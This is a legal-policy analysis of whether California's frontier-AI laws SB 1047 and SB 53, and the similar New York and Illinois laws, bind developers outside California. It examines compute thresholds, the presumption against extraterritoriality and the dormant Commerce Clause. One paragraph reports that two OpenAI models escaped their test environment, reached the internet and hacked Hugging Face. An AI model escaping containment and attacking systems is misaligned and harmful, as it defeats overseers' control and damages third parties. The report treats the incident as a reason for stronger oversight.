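# California's SB 1047 and SB 53: Do They Reach AI Developers Outside California?

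## What are SB 1047 and SB 53, and which developers do they cover?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. The Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so it never took effect. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill sorted models by size and cost instead of by actual risk. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter bill that relies mostly on disclosure. It has been in force since 1 January 2026.

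The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) reports that California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies worldwide, which leaves 18 elsewhere. Many state laws apply only where there is a nexus, or connection, with the state, such as an office there or sales to its residents. A law that applies to people or conduct outside the state has extraterritorial reach. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 contains a general nexus requirement. Their wording therefore gives only the outer limit of their reach, and courts may well apply them more narrowly.

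Both bills measure a model by the number of computing operations, such as single multiplications, used to train it. The main threshold in both is 10^26 operations. A chip that does 4×10^14 useful operations a second would take about 7,900 years to reach it, and 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that when SB 53 passed, outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

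### SB 1047's definitions

SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), placed its main duties on the developer of a "covered model". A model could qualify in two ways:

- its training used more than 10^26 operations, and that computing cost more than $100 million; or
- someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

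The developer would have had to estimate the training cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so the figure would have been the same whether the company owned its chips or rented them. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation-count thresholds by regulation, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

A "developer" was any person that did this training, and "person" included individuals, companies, associations and every other nongovernmental organisation. The definition would have excluded a foreign ministry's own laboratory but covered a foreign company, regardless of where it had its headquarters, chips or customers. Wiener described the bill as covering companies doing business in California, but that phrase is not in the enrolled text, the final version that both houses passed.

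The bill's definitions mentioned California as a place only once, apart from a reference to the state's consumer price index. They defined "critical infrastructure" as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". The effect had to be in California, but the power plant or network itself could be in Nevada. The term mattered for only one of the harms the bill aimed to prevent, cyberattacks on such infrastructure. Another of those harms, mass casualties from a biological weapon, counted wherever it happened.

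SB 1047 would also have regulated some companies that didn't train AI models themselves. Anyone operating a sufficiently powerful computing cluster would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether they intended to train one, and be able to shut down their computing. This provision also had no geographic limit. If a French lab had rented a data centre in Norway to train a covered model, the bill would have covered both the lab and the data centre's operator.

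### SB 53's definitions

SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), keeps SB 1047's training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its cost test. Its definitions build on one another.

Under SB 53, a *frontier model* is a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have covered AI models of any kind, so a very large model that only designed proteins could have been a covered model under that bill but would probably not be a frontier model under SB 53.

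A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing on it. Because intent counts, a company qualifies as soon as it starts a training run that it plans to take past the threshold.

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An *affiliate* is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. A ten-person lab in a corporate group with revenues above that threshold is therefore a large frontier developer once it trains a frontier model. The revenue does not have to come from AI or from California.

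None of these definitions mentions a place, and the act does not define "person". The closest the act comes to a territorial rule is in the whistleblower provisions, which allow an employee to seek an injunction in any county where the violation allegedly occurred or where the "person resides or transacts business". This determines which court may hear the case but does not narrow the class of frontier developers. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

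A company is not covered just because it is in California. A San Francisco firm that only sells access to other people's models, for example, is not a developer under either bill because it has not trained a model.

### What sets off the duties, and what a breach costs

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have three things in place before training began: cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send another to the state's Attorney General. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. Because some duties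 applied before training, even a Paris lab using servers in Finland would have had to send California a safety protocol before it had a product or customers anywhere.

SB 53 has no such pre-training duties. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the law's remaining duties as "deployment-stage obligations". That description fits the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

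To deploy a model is to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Singer and Phillips-Robins say the duty arises when a developer releases a model "in California", but they added those two words. Under the statute's wording, releasing a model only to customers in Japan would be a deployment.

The rest of SB 53 applies whether or not a developer deploys its model, so the think tank's label is a little too narrow. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone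 is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As written, the law imposes these duties even on a company that keeps its model in-house on another continent.

SB 53's penalties are much smaller than those in SB 1047. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, where the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Courts could also have awarded damages and held affiliates jointly liable if a group had structured itself to unreasonably avoid liability. Joint liability would have mattered to a foreign group whose only presence in California was a thinly funded subsidiary.

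SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and only large frontier developers face them. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law but face no civil penalty for violating them, although their safety staff can sue if the developer retaliates against them for speaking up.

### Three invented developers

The examples in the table show how the thresholds apply. They assume a chip that does 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. In an hour, it performs 4×10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44×10^18 operations. A French lab that trains a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 operations would need about 139 million chip-hours, which would cost about $278 million. The other costs are calculated the same way.

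| Developer | Operations | Compute cost | Under SB 1047 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State company, revenue $200 billion | 3×10^26 | $417 million | Developer of a covered model | Large frontier developer |
| French lab, revenue $300 million | 2×10^26 | $278 million | Developer of a covered model | Frontier developer, not large |
| Chinese conglomerate's lab | 5×10^24 | $7 million | Outside | Outside |

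The Washington company has every duty under both bills. It could face a penalty of up to about $42 million for a first serious violation under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

The French lab's training run meets SB 1047's cost test, and cloud prices would have to fall below 72 cents a chip-hour to bring it under $100 million. At $2 a chip-hour, the cost test excludes no run above the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, because a run of exactly that size already costs $139 million. The test would have started to exempt developers only once computing became about 28% cheaper.

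Under SB 53, the French lab must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model and must report critical incidents. It does not have to publish a framework or submit summaries of internal-use risk, and it faces no civil penalty. That would change if the lab belonged to a group with another $250 million in revenue, because the total of $550 million would make it a large frontier developer even if it had trained nothing new.

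The Chinese lab is not covered because its training run is only one-twentieth of the threshold. Its nationality is irrelevant. Its parent's revenue would matter only if the lab were already a frontier developer, and having millions of users in Los Angeles would not make it one. A real Chinese company, DeepSeek, was in a similar position when SB 53 passed. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that its latest models fell below 10^26, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

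### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Many companies adapt model weights released by others instead of training a large model from scratch. Suppose a Toronto company spends 10^24 operations fine-tuning a base model that took 2×10^26 operations to train. Under SB 1047, the company would clearly not have been a developer, because its fine-tuning was far below the threshold of 3×10^25 operations.

SB 53 is less clear. The operation count for a frontier model includes "the original training run" as well as any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the Toronto company's product, at 2.01×10^26 operations, is a frontier model. Whether the company is a frontier *developer* depends on a different clause, which requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the specification, and the company itself has used only 10^24 operations.

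SB 53 is probably best read as not counting the base model's compute against the fine-tuner. Otherwise the clause about how much compute the person has used would add nothing, since anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically satisfy it. The California Legislature also said in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The opposite reading has some support, because the clause refers back to the whole technical specification, including the sentence that adds in the original training run, and the act requires courts to construe it liberally.

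The narrow reading also has the odd result that a frontier model could have no frontier developer. If one lab trains a base model with 8×10^25 operations and another company adds 3×10^25, the finished model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that many operations itself.

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department invited public input until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Any change would need a new act of the Legislature.

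### The scope of New York's and Illinois's laws

Two other states have since passed laws covering the same developers, and their drafters treated location differently. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

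The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), had thresholds closer to SB 1047's and applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate it) as a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The hypothetical Chinese lab's $7 million run could have met that definition, but the act's duties would not have applied to the lab unless its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million.

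The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops distillation and adopts SB 53's definitions almost word for word, including the one that leaves the treatment of fine-tuning unclear. Unlike SB 53, both versions contain a clause limiting the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, from a firm that tracks state legislation, suggests that this clause could help the act survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits state burdens on interstate commerce.

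The clause requires the model to have a connection to New York, but the company can be anywhere. The French lab is covered if it opens its chatbot to New Yorkers, but not if it trains in France and keeps the model out of New York. The text of SB 53 has no such exception. A lab that publishes its weights may find it hard to keep its model out of New York, because anybody could run it on a server in Manhattan and the clause does not specify who has to be operating it.

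Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out its requirement of annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York imposes. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

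Illinois's definitions closely follow SB 53's, but its definition of a frontier developer omits the words about what "the person has used". This makes it somewhat easier to count a base model's compute toward a fine-tuner's total. There is no general scope clause, and only a filing duty similar to one in New York's amended act requires a link to the state. Under that duty, a large frontier developer must keep a current disclosure statement on file and pay a fee if it builds, releases or runs a frontier model even partly within Illinois. A lab with no activity in Illinois has nothing to file, but as the text is written, it must still report critical safety incidents to Illinois officials.

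Crowell & Moring read all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in their view includes effectively every major frontier developer in the world. That reading is close to the wording of New York's law but narrower than the wording of California's and Illinois's, because the general duties in those two states do not depend on anyone in the state being able to use the model.

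## What did Wiener and his critics say about labs outside California?

In June 2024 Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and coaches young startups, sent California lawmakers a letter against SB 1047. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 companies signed it. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter the voice of "Little Tech". Among other objections, the signatories wrote, "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written", and argued that this would create "a massive incentive" to move AI work out of the state.

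On 1 July, Wiener replied to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had made similar claims. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called the claim about location false. He wrote that the bill "applies to any developer doing business in California", wherever its headquarters, just as the state's privacy laws do. He argued that a lab could avoid the bill only by giving up its business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy. He also wrote that "Miami and Austin are not a thing" and doubted that AI companies would want to leave the Bay Area.

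Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on 2 August in a letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He pointed out that nothing in the bill required a developer to do business in California, deal with Californians or "interact with the state in any way". He concluded that the bill covered nobody outside California, because courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, and that developers could therefore avoid it by moving out of the state.

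### What the text supported

The bill's wording did not support Y Combinator's claim. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 18 June, shows that by June the definition of a developer did not mention location, so nothing in the bill "as written" exempted companies outside California. The claim depends on the legal presumption that Ramaswamy raised six weeks later.

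Wiener was right that a company's headquarters didn't matter, but the "doing business" condition he described is in the privacy act, not in SB 1047. The act's definition of a business, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, covers only a company "that does business in the State of California" and meets a further test, such as annual revenue above $25 million. The act protects only California residents, and it exempts any handling of personal data that takes place wholly outside the state. The net neutrality law Wiener wrote in 2018, his other favourite precedent, is similarly limited to broadband service "provided to customers in California". SB 1047 had no such condition, so it would have covered a Texas lab that trained a covered model and sold nothing in California, even though Wiener's description excluded such a lab.

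Andreessen Horowitz described the text correctly on this point. The Legislature then amended the bill in August, and the final version addressed at least two of the firm's other complaints. It no longer required a certification under penalty of perjury, and it covered fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. It still did not require a link to California. Wiener nevertheless repeated his "doing business" account on 11 and 21 August, without citing a clause for it either time.

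### How a court might read the silence

In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court restated the presumption against extraterritorial application. Under this rule of interpretation, a California statute does not govern events outside the state unless the Legislature clearly expressed that intention or a court can reasonably infer it from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

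The case concerned three Oracle instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and sometimes travelled to California to work. The court based its decision on where the work took place. It held that, although the instructors lived elsewhere, California's overtime rules applied to the full days and weeks they worked in California. It refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to their claims for overtime worked in other states, even though Oracle had its headquarters in California.

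Two of the cases Ramaswamy cited follow the same pattern as *Sullivan*, which he did not cite. In *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), the court refused to apply California's workers' compensation law to an injury in Alaska, although the worker had been hired in California. In *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation* (2020), according to Ramaswamy, a court held that California labor law did not cover a nonresident's work in other states, even though she periodically worked in California.

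His remaining authority was the US Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which he quoted for the principle that a state's legislative power ends at its own territory. The letter confuses that principle with the presumption. The principle limits what a state may do, and a legislature can't remove that limit by drafting more clearly. The presumption is only a default assumption about what a legislature meant, and one plain sentence in the bill could have overcome it.

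Applying the presumption to AI is harder than applying it to a day's work, because a frontier model can be trained in one state, released from another and used everywhere. A court would have to decide which event each duty regulates. SB 1047's pre-training duties regulated preparations for training, which a Texas lab would make in Texas. Its release duties regulated making the model available, which happens at least partly in California if Californians can use it. So a court could well have applied the release duties to the Texas lab but not the pre-training ones.

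Some arguments supported a wider reading of SB 1047. A law confined to California labs would leave much of the danger untouched, because a model trained in Texas could help somebody attack a California power grid. The bill also directed courts to construe it liberally. But the broad word "person" would not have helped much, since the presumption against extraterritoriality exists to narrow such words. Wiener's letters would probably have carried little weight either, because California courts are reluctant to treat one legislator's view as the intention of the whole Legislature. Even if a court had accepted the letters, they supported applying the law only to companies doing business in the state.

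The table compares the readings for a lab that trains a covered model in Texas.

| Reading of SB 1047 | Offers the model to Californians | Withholds the model but sells other software in California | Has no business in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal wording | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Wiener | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
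| Presumption applied duty by duty | Covered for release, probably not for training | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The outcome in the last row seems the most likely, though no court ever had to interpret SB 1047. SB 53 raises the same problem. Developers publish its transparency report when they release a model, so the report is connected to California whenever Californians get the model. The connection is weaker for the summaries of risk from internal use, which a Texas lab might have to submit for a model used only in its own offices.

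### Too much reach or too little?

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that SB 1047 violated the dormant Commerce Clause because its burden on interstate commerce far exceeded its benefit to California. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill could not regulate developers elsewhere. A state law burdens interstate commerce more when it binds more out-of-state companies. If SB 1047 bound only developers in California, it might have given them a reason to move, but it would not have regulated labs in Texas or Washington.

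The two complaints make sense as alternatives. Either the bill reached labs outside California and was open to constitutional attack, or it did not reach them and was easy to avoid. Lawyers often argue this way, but Ramaswamy asserted both points as true, joining them with "In addition".

Rules for California labs could burden interstate commerce by raising the price or delaying the release of products sold nationwide, even if developers could escape the rules by moving. In that case, the bill would do California little good, and even a modest burden might outweigh the benefit. But Ramaswamy didn't make that argument. He called the benefits "essentially nil" mainly because existing law already punishes the creation of bioweapons and large cyberattacks.

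Withholding models from California, as critics warned developers would do, would not necessarily have exempted them from SB 1047. Ramaswamy pointed to Apple and Meta, which had recently announced that they would withhold some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Withholding a model helps a company only if the law's application depends on releasing it in that place. Doing so would have changed nothing under SB 1047's literal wording, and under Wiener's reading it would not have helped Apple or Meta, which do plenty of other business in California.

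Wiener's prediction that nobody would leave also depended on the bill's reach. He noted that the technology industry had forecast an exodus over the privacy law and that none followed. But a company that moves to Austin and keeps its California customers is still subject to the privacy law, so the lack of an exodus is good evidence only about laws with a similar reach. If courts had confined SB 1047 to conduct inside California, a lab could have meaningfully reduced its compliance costs by moving. On the other side, Andreessen Horowitz cited evidence such as Tesla's move to Texas and California's ninth place among the states for new technology businesses in 2023. Those facts bear on the state's general business climate and don't show how labs respond to a safety law.

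### Who should regulate frontier AI?

Critics also questioned whether a state should write these rules at all. Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. Lofgren (2024) said that she rarely commented on state legislation but felt obliged to because her committee had jurisdiction over AI. She warned that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California", and that the bill could hurt American competitiveness. Her main complaint, though, was that the science of AI safety was too immature to support such requirements, an objection that would apply equally to a federal law. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress later urged Newsom to veto the bill.

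OpenAI (2024) made the fullest case for federal control in a letter dated 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. He said that states competing for the same few specialists would spread them too thin. He also argued that a single federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over China, whereas a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. Kwon saw a smaller role for the states, which could legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help build data centres and power plants.

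Ramaswamy also emphasized China in Andreessen Horowitz's letter, writing that Chinese companies were catching up fast and that California risked losing developers to other countries, including China. The strength of this argument again depends on the bill's reach. As he read it, SB 1047 would have burdened Californian labs but not Chinese ones. Its literal wording covered both, although California would have struggled to collect a penalty from a Chinese lab with no assets in the United States.

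Wiener answered that Congress had not acted. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He listed data privacy, social media and net neutrality as areas where California had stepped in. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), issued the same day as OpenAI's letter, he agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He said that by OpenAI's logic, California would never have passed its privacy law and Californians would have no protection for their data. He added that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill.

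This is a good reply to the charge that California should wait, but it does less to justify regulating a lab in another state. When Congress has not legislated, no federal statute displaces a state's law, but the state's territorial reach stays the same. California's privacy and net neutrality laws regulate companies based elsewhere in their dealings with Californians, and SB 1047's wording went further.

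### Newsom's two messages

Newsom vetoed the bill but sided with Wiener on the state's role. In his veto message, he disagreed with those who thought California had no part in regulating AI's national security implications, which had been OpenAI's central argument five weeks earlier. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did not act, but it had to rest on evidence and science. He did not object to the bill's effect on developers in other states. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the veto left AI companies under no binding rules, given Congress's "continuing paralysis".

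A year later, Newsom wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that California could offer "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", particularly without national standards. Because a blueprint is for other governments to copy, the phrase is weak evidence that he expected SB 53 itself to bind labs with no California ties. He also wrote that the law would give Californians, "and by extension, the nation", more confidence in frontier models. That would be true even if the law bound only labs in California, because people across the country use those labs' models.

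Newsom wrote that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, California should align its rules with them so that companies did not face duplicate or conflicting duties. SB 53 already allows this for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter, and a developer that declares its intention to follow that rule, and does so, satisfies California's requirement. The federal rule need not require developers to send any reports to California.

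### Who changed position on SB 53?

Anthropic had cautiously supported SB 1047, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The Hill reported that its co-founder Jack Clark praised the bill for requiring transparency "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates" but called federal standards essential to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic thus preferred federal rules, as OpenAI did, but would accept a state law in the meantime.

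The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed SB 1047 in June 2024, but by September 2025 they opposed SB 53 only "unless amended", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The Chamber of Progress opposed both bills. By that September, the Legislature had raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped mandatory audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. None of the amendments the committee listed limited the bill to developers with a connection to California.

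Andreessen Horowitz still objected to states leading on AI regulation. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for startups, but that its greatest danger was the precedent it set for states, rather than the federal government, to govern the national AI market. Y Combinator's position is unclear, and the committee's summary of supporters and opponents does not mention the firm.

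In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This would have helped labs abroad, since a French company following the European code would not have had to do anything more to comply with California's rules. SB 53 adopted only a much narrower provision, which lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by following federal rules.

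In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) traces the request to an incident in late July, when two OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, as SB 53 did not require it to. The company now wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

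OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so applying such a duty to it would raise no territorial question. A lab that trains in Texas or France would have the duty before its model had any users in California, and the presumption against extraterritorial application is hardest to overcome in that situation.

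## Does federal law let California regulate developers elsewhere?

Even if SB 53 explicitly bound a lab in Texas, the US Constitution might not allow it. The main obstacle is the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule the Supreme Court has inferred since the 1800s from Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. It bars states from obstructing that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law.

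### How the dormant Commerce Clause works

A state law almost always fails if it discriminates against outsiders. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a discussion among three appellate lawyers, Paul Mezzina gives two examples: New Jersey closed its landfills to other states' garbage, and Hawaii gave a tax break to liquor made from Hawaiian produce. SB 1047 and SB 53 don't discriminate this way, because they apply the same thresholds to developers in San Francisco and Seattle, and most leading AI companies are in California anyway.

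An older rule, usually cited to *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), bars a state from controlling conduct wholly outside its borders. Connecticut had required beer shippers to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighbouring states, which limited what they could charge in Massachusetts. The Supreme Court struck the law down and stated the rule very broadly, saying that a state could not apply its law to commerce wholly beyond its borders, "whether or not the commerce has effects within the State".

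A law that passes both of those tests still faces Pike balancing, under which a state may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive in relation to the local benefits. The test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. Mezzina thinks judges applying this test mostly look for "red flags", such as a severe burden or a far-fetched benefit. His example is Iowa's ban on 65-foot truck trailers, which were standard in the rest of the Midwest. The Court didn't believe they were more dangerous than the 55-foot trailers Iowa allowed.

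### What the pork case changed

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. They argued that a state law is almost automatically void if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

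All nine justices rejected that argument. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, read *Healy* and similar cases as decisions about price rules that protected local businesses. But in a footnote he distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) because the law in that case directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. Allon Kedem, another of a16z's panelists, notes that the majority also mentioned limits that come from the equal sovereignty of the states and don't depend on the dormant Commerce Clause.

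California may ban the in-state sale of pork from badly treated pigs. Mezzina contrasts this with a hypothetical California law that makes it illegal to raise pigs that way in Iowa if the pork later reaches California. The farmer might have to make the same changes under either law, but the second would regulate the Iowa farm directly, and Mezzina thinks that would still raise serious constitutional questions.

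The justices divided much more on Pike balancing:

- Six of them wanted to keep the test. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections.
- Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan thought the farmers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce in the first place, partly because a farmer could keep separate herds or stop selling in California.
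- Barrett and the four partial dissenters, led by Chief Justice Roberts, thought the farmers had plausibly alleged such a burden.

Five justices found the alleged burden substantial, but the farmers lost because Barrett, one of the five, would not weigh that burden against the law's benefits. Lower courts must now decide which view binds them. Mezzina says there is an argument that the four-justice view on burden controls, even though five justices disagreed with it.

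Two earlier decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are closer to the AI bills than the pork case is. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), it struck down a rule that made Californians pay artists a royalty when they resold art in other states. In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018), it stopped California officials from penalising a company for how it disposed of medical waste from California in other states. Both decisions relied on *Healy*'s broad language, which *Ross* narrowed, but they may well survive because they concerned direct control of out-of-state conduct. The Eighth Circuit still enforces a version of the rule against such control. In 2025, it struck down a Minnesota law that controlled the prices of drugs sold in other states if the drugs later reached a Minnesota patient.

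### The case against state AI laws

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) expanded Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 argument. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. They wrote before Newsom signed SB 53 and discussed other legislation, mainly New York's RAISE Act, Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination and AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions.

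Perault and Ramaswamy's best argument is that AI developers lack the choices that pork farmers had. A farmer can stop selling to California, keep a separate herd for it, or raise prices. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't stop somebody from running the model in California, and even a ban in the licence would be easy to ignore. A safety protocol covers the whole model, so the developer can't apply one only in California. If the developer gives its product away, it also has no price to raise. They concede that a judge might treat free access as just a preferred business model, which *Ross* does not protect.

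They are less persuasive on costs and benefits. Much of their case concerns small startups without a lawyer on staff, but SB 53 applies only to companies that train frontier models, and its heavier duties apply only to the large ones. They say paperwork rules do little for safety, which may be true, but after *Ross* a court is unlikely to second-guess a legislature on that without strong evidence. They also write that the four dissenters in *Ross* would have invalidated the pork law, but those justices would have sent the case back for the Ninth Circuit to weigh the law's costs and benefits.

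Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law relies more on the structure of the Constitution. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that the security risks of frontier models put their regulation "squarely and exclusively" in federal hands, and that a state's authority ends at its border however large its economy. He distinguished *Ross* on the ground that "a pig is a pig", while a model trained to meet one state's rules differs from one trained to meet another's. He argued that a lab can't afford a separate training run for each of the 50 states, so one state's demands would change the product everyone gets.

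That is a real difference from the pork case, but it matters only when a state's rule affects training. A lab can publish one safety framework for all 50 states. Frazier himself would let states "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts". His claim of exclusive federal power is harder to accept, because courts don't ordinarily bar states from regulating a subject just because it is nationally important and Congress has not acted.

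Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh answered part of this case before the AI bills existed, in a 2023 *Texas Law Review* article on state regulation of online behaviour. They argued that the dormant Commerce Clause leaves states considerable room to regulate where an online service can use geolocation to tell which users are in the state. The service can then follow the state's rule for those users only. Mezzina describes a similar dispute over a California law on closed captions, in which California argued that CNN could caption its videos for Californians alone. A chatbot company can separate its users in the same way, but the argument doesn't apply to published weights, or to a duty that takes effect before a model has users.

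### SB 1047's training rules and SB 53's reports

Applying these tests to California's AI bills means reasoning from cases about pork, art and medical waste, so any answer is an inference.

SB 1047's duties before training are the hardest to defend. They would have required a Texas lab to have certain cybersecurity and shutdown controls in Texas before it began training, even if the model never reached a Californian. This resembles Mezzina's rule for Iowa farms but has even less connection to California, since his rule applied only to pork that reached the state. Frazier's point about training runs also counts against these duties, because another state could have demanded different controls for the same run.

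The Legislature could have protected much of SB 1047 by drafting it as a sales rule, barring anyone from offering Californians a covered model trained without those controls. Like the pork farmer, a lab could then have chosen to comply or stay out of California. The bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was closer to a sales rule, but it applied to releases everywhere.

SB 53's transparency report is the easiest duty to defend when Californians can use the model, because it works like a product label and does not require the developer to change the product. William Jay, one of a16z's panelists, grants that a disclosure requirement might not seem a very large burden if a court were only weighing the burden on interstate commerce against the local benefits. He objects to laws that bar a developer from deploying a model anywhere until it has filed paperwork with one state, which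 he compares to needing that state's permission. His objection applies only partly to SB 53. The developer must publish the report by the time it deploys the model, even if it deploys only in Japan, but it does so on its own website, and California has no power to reject the report.

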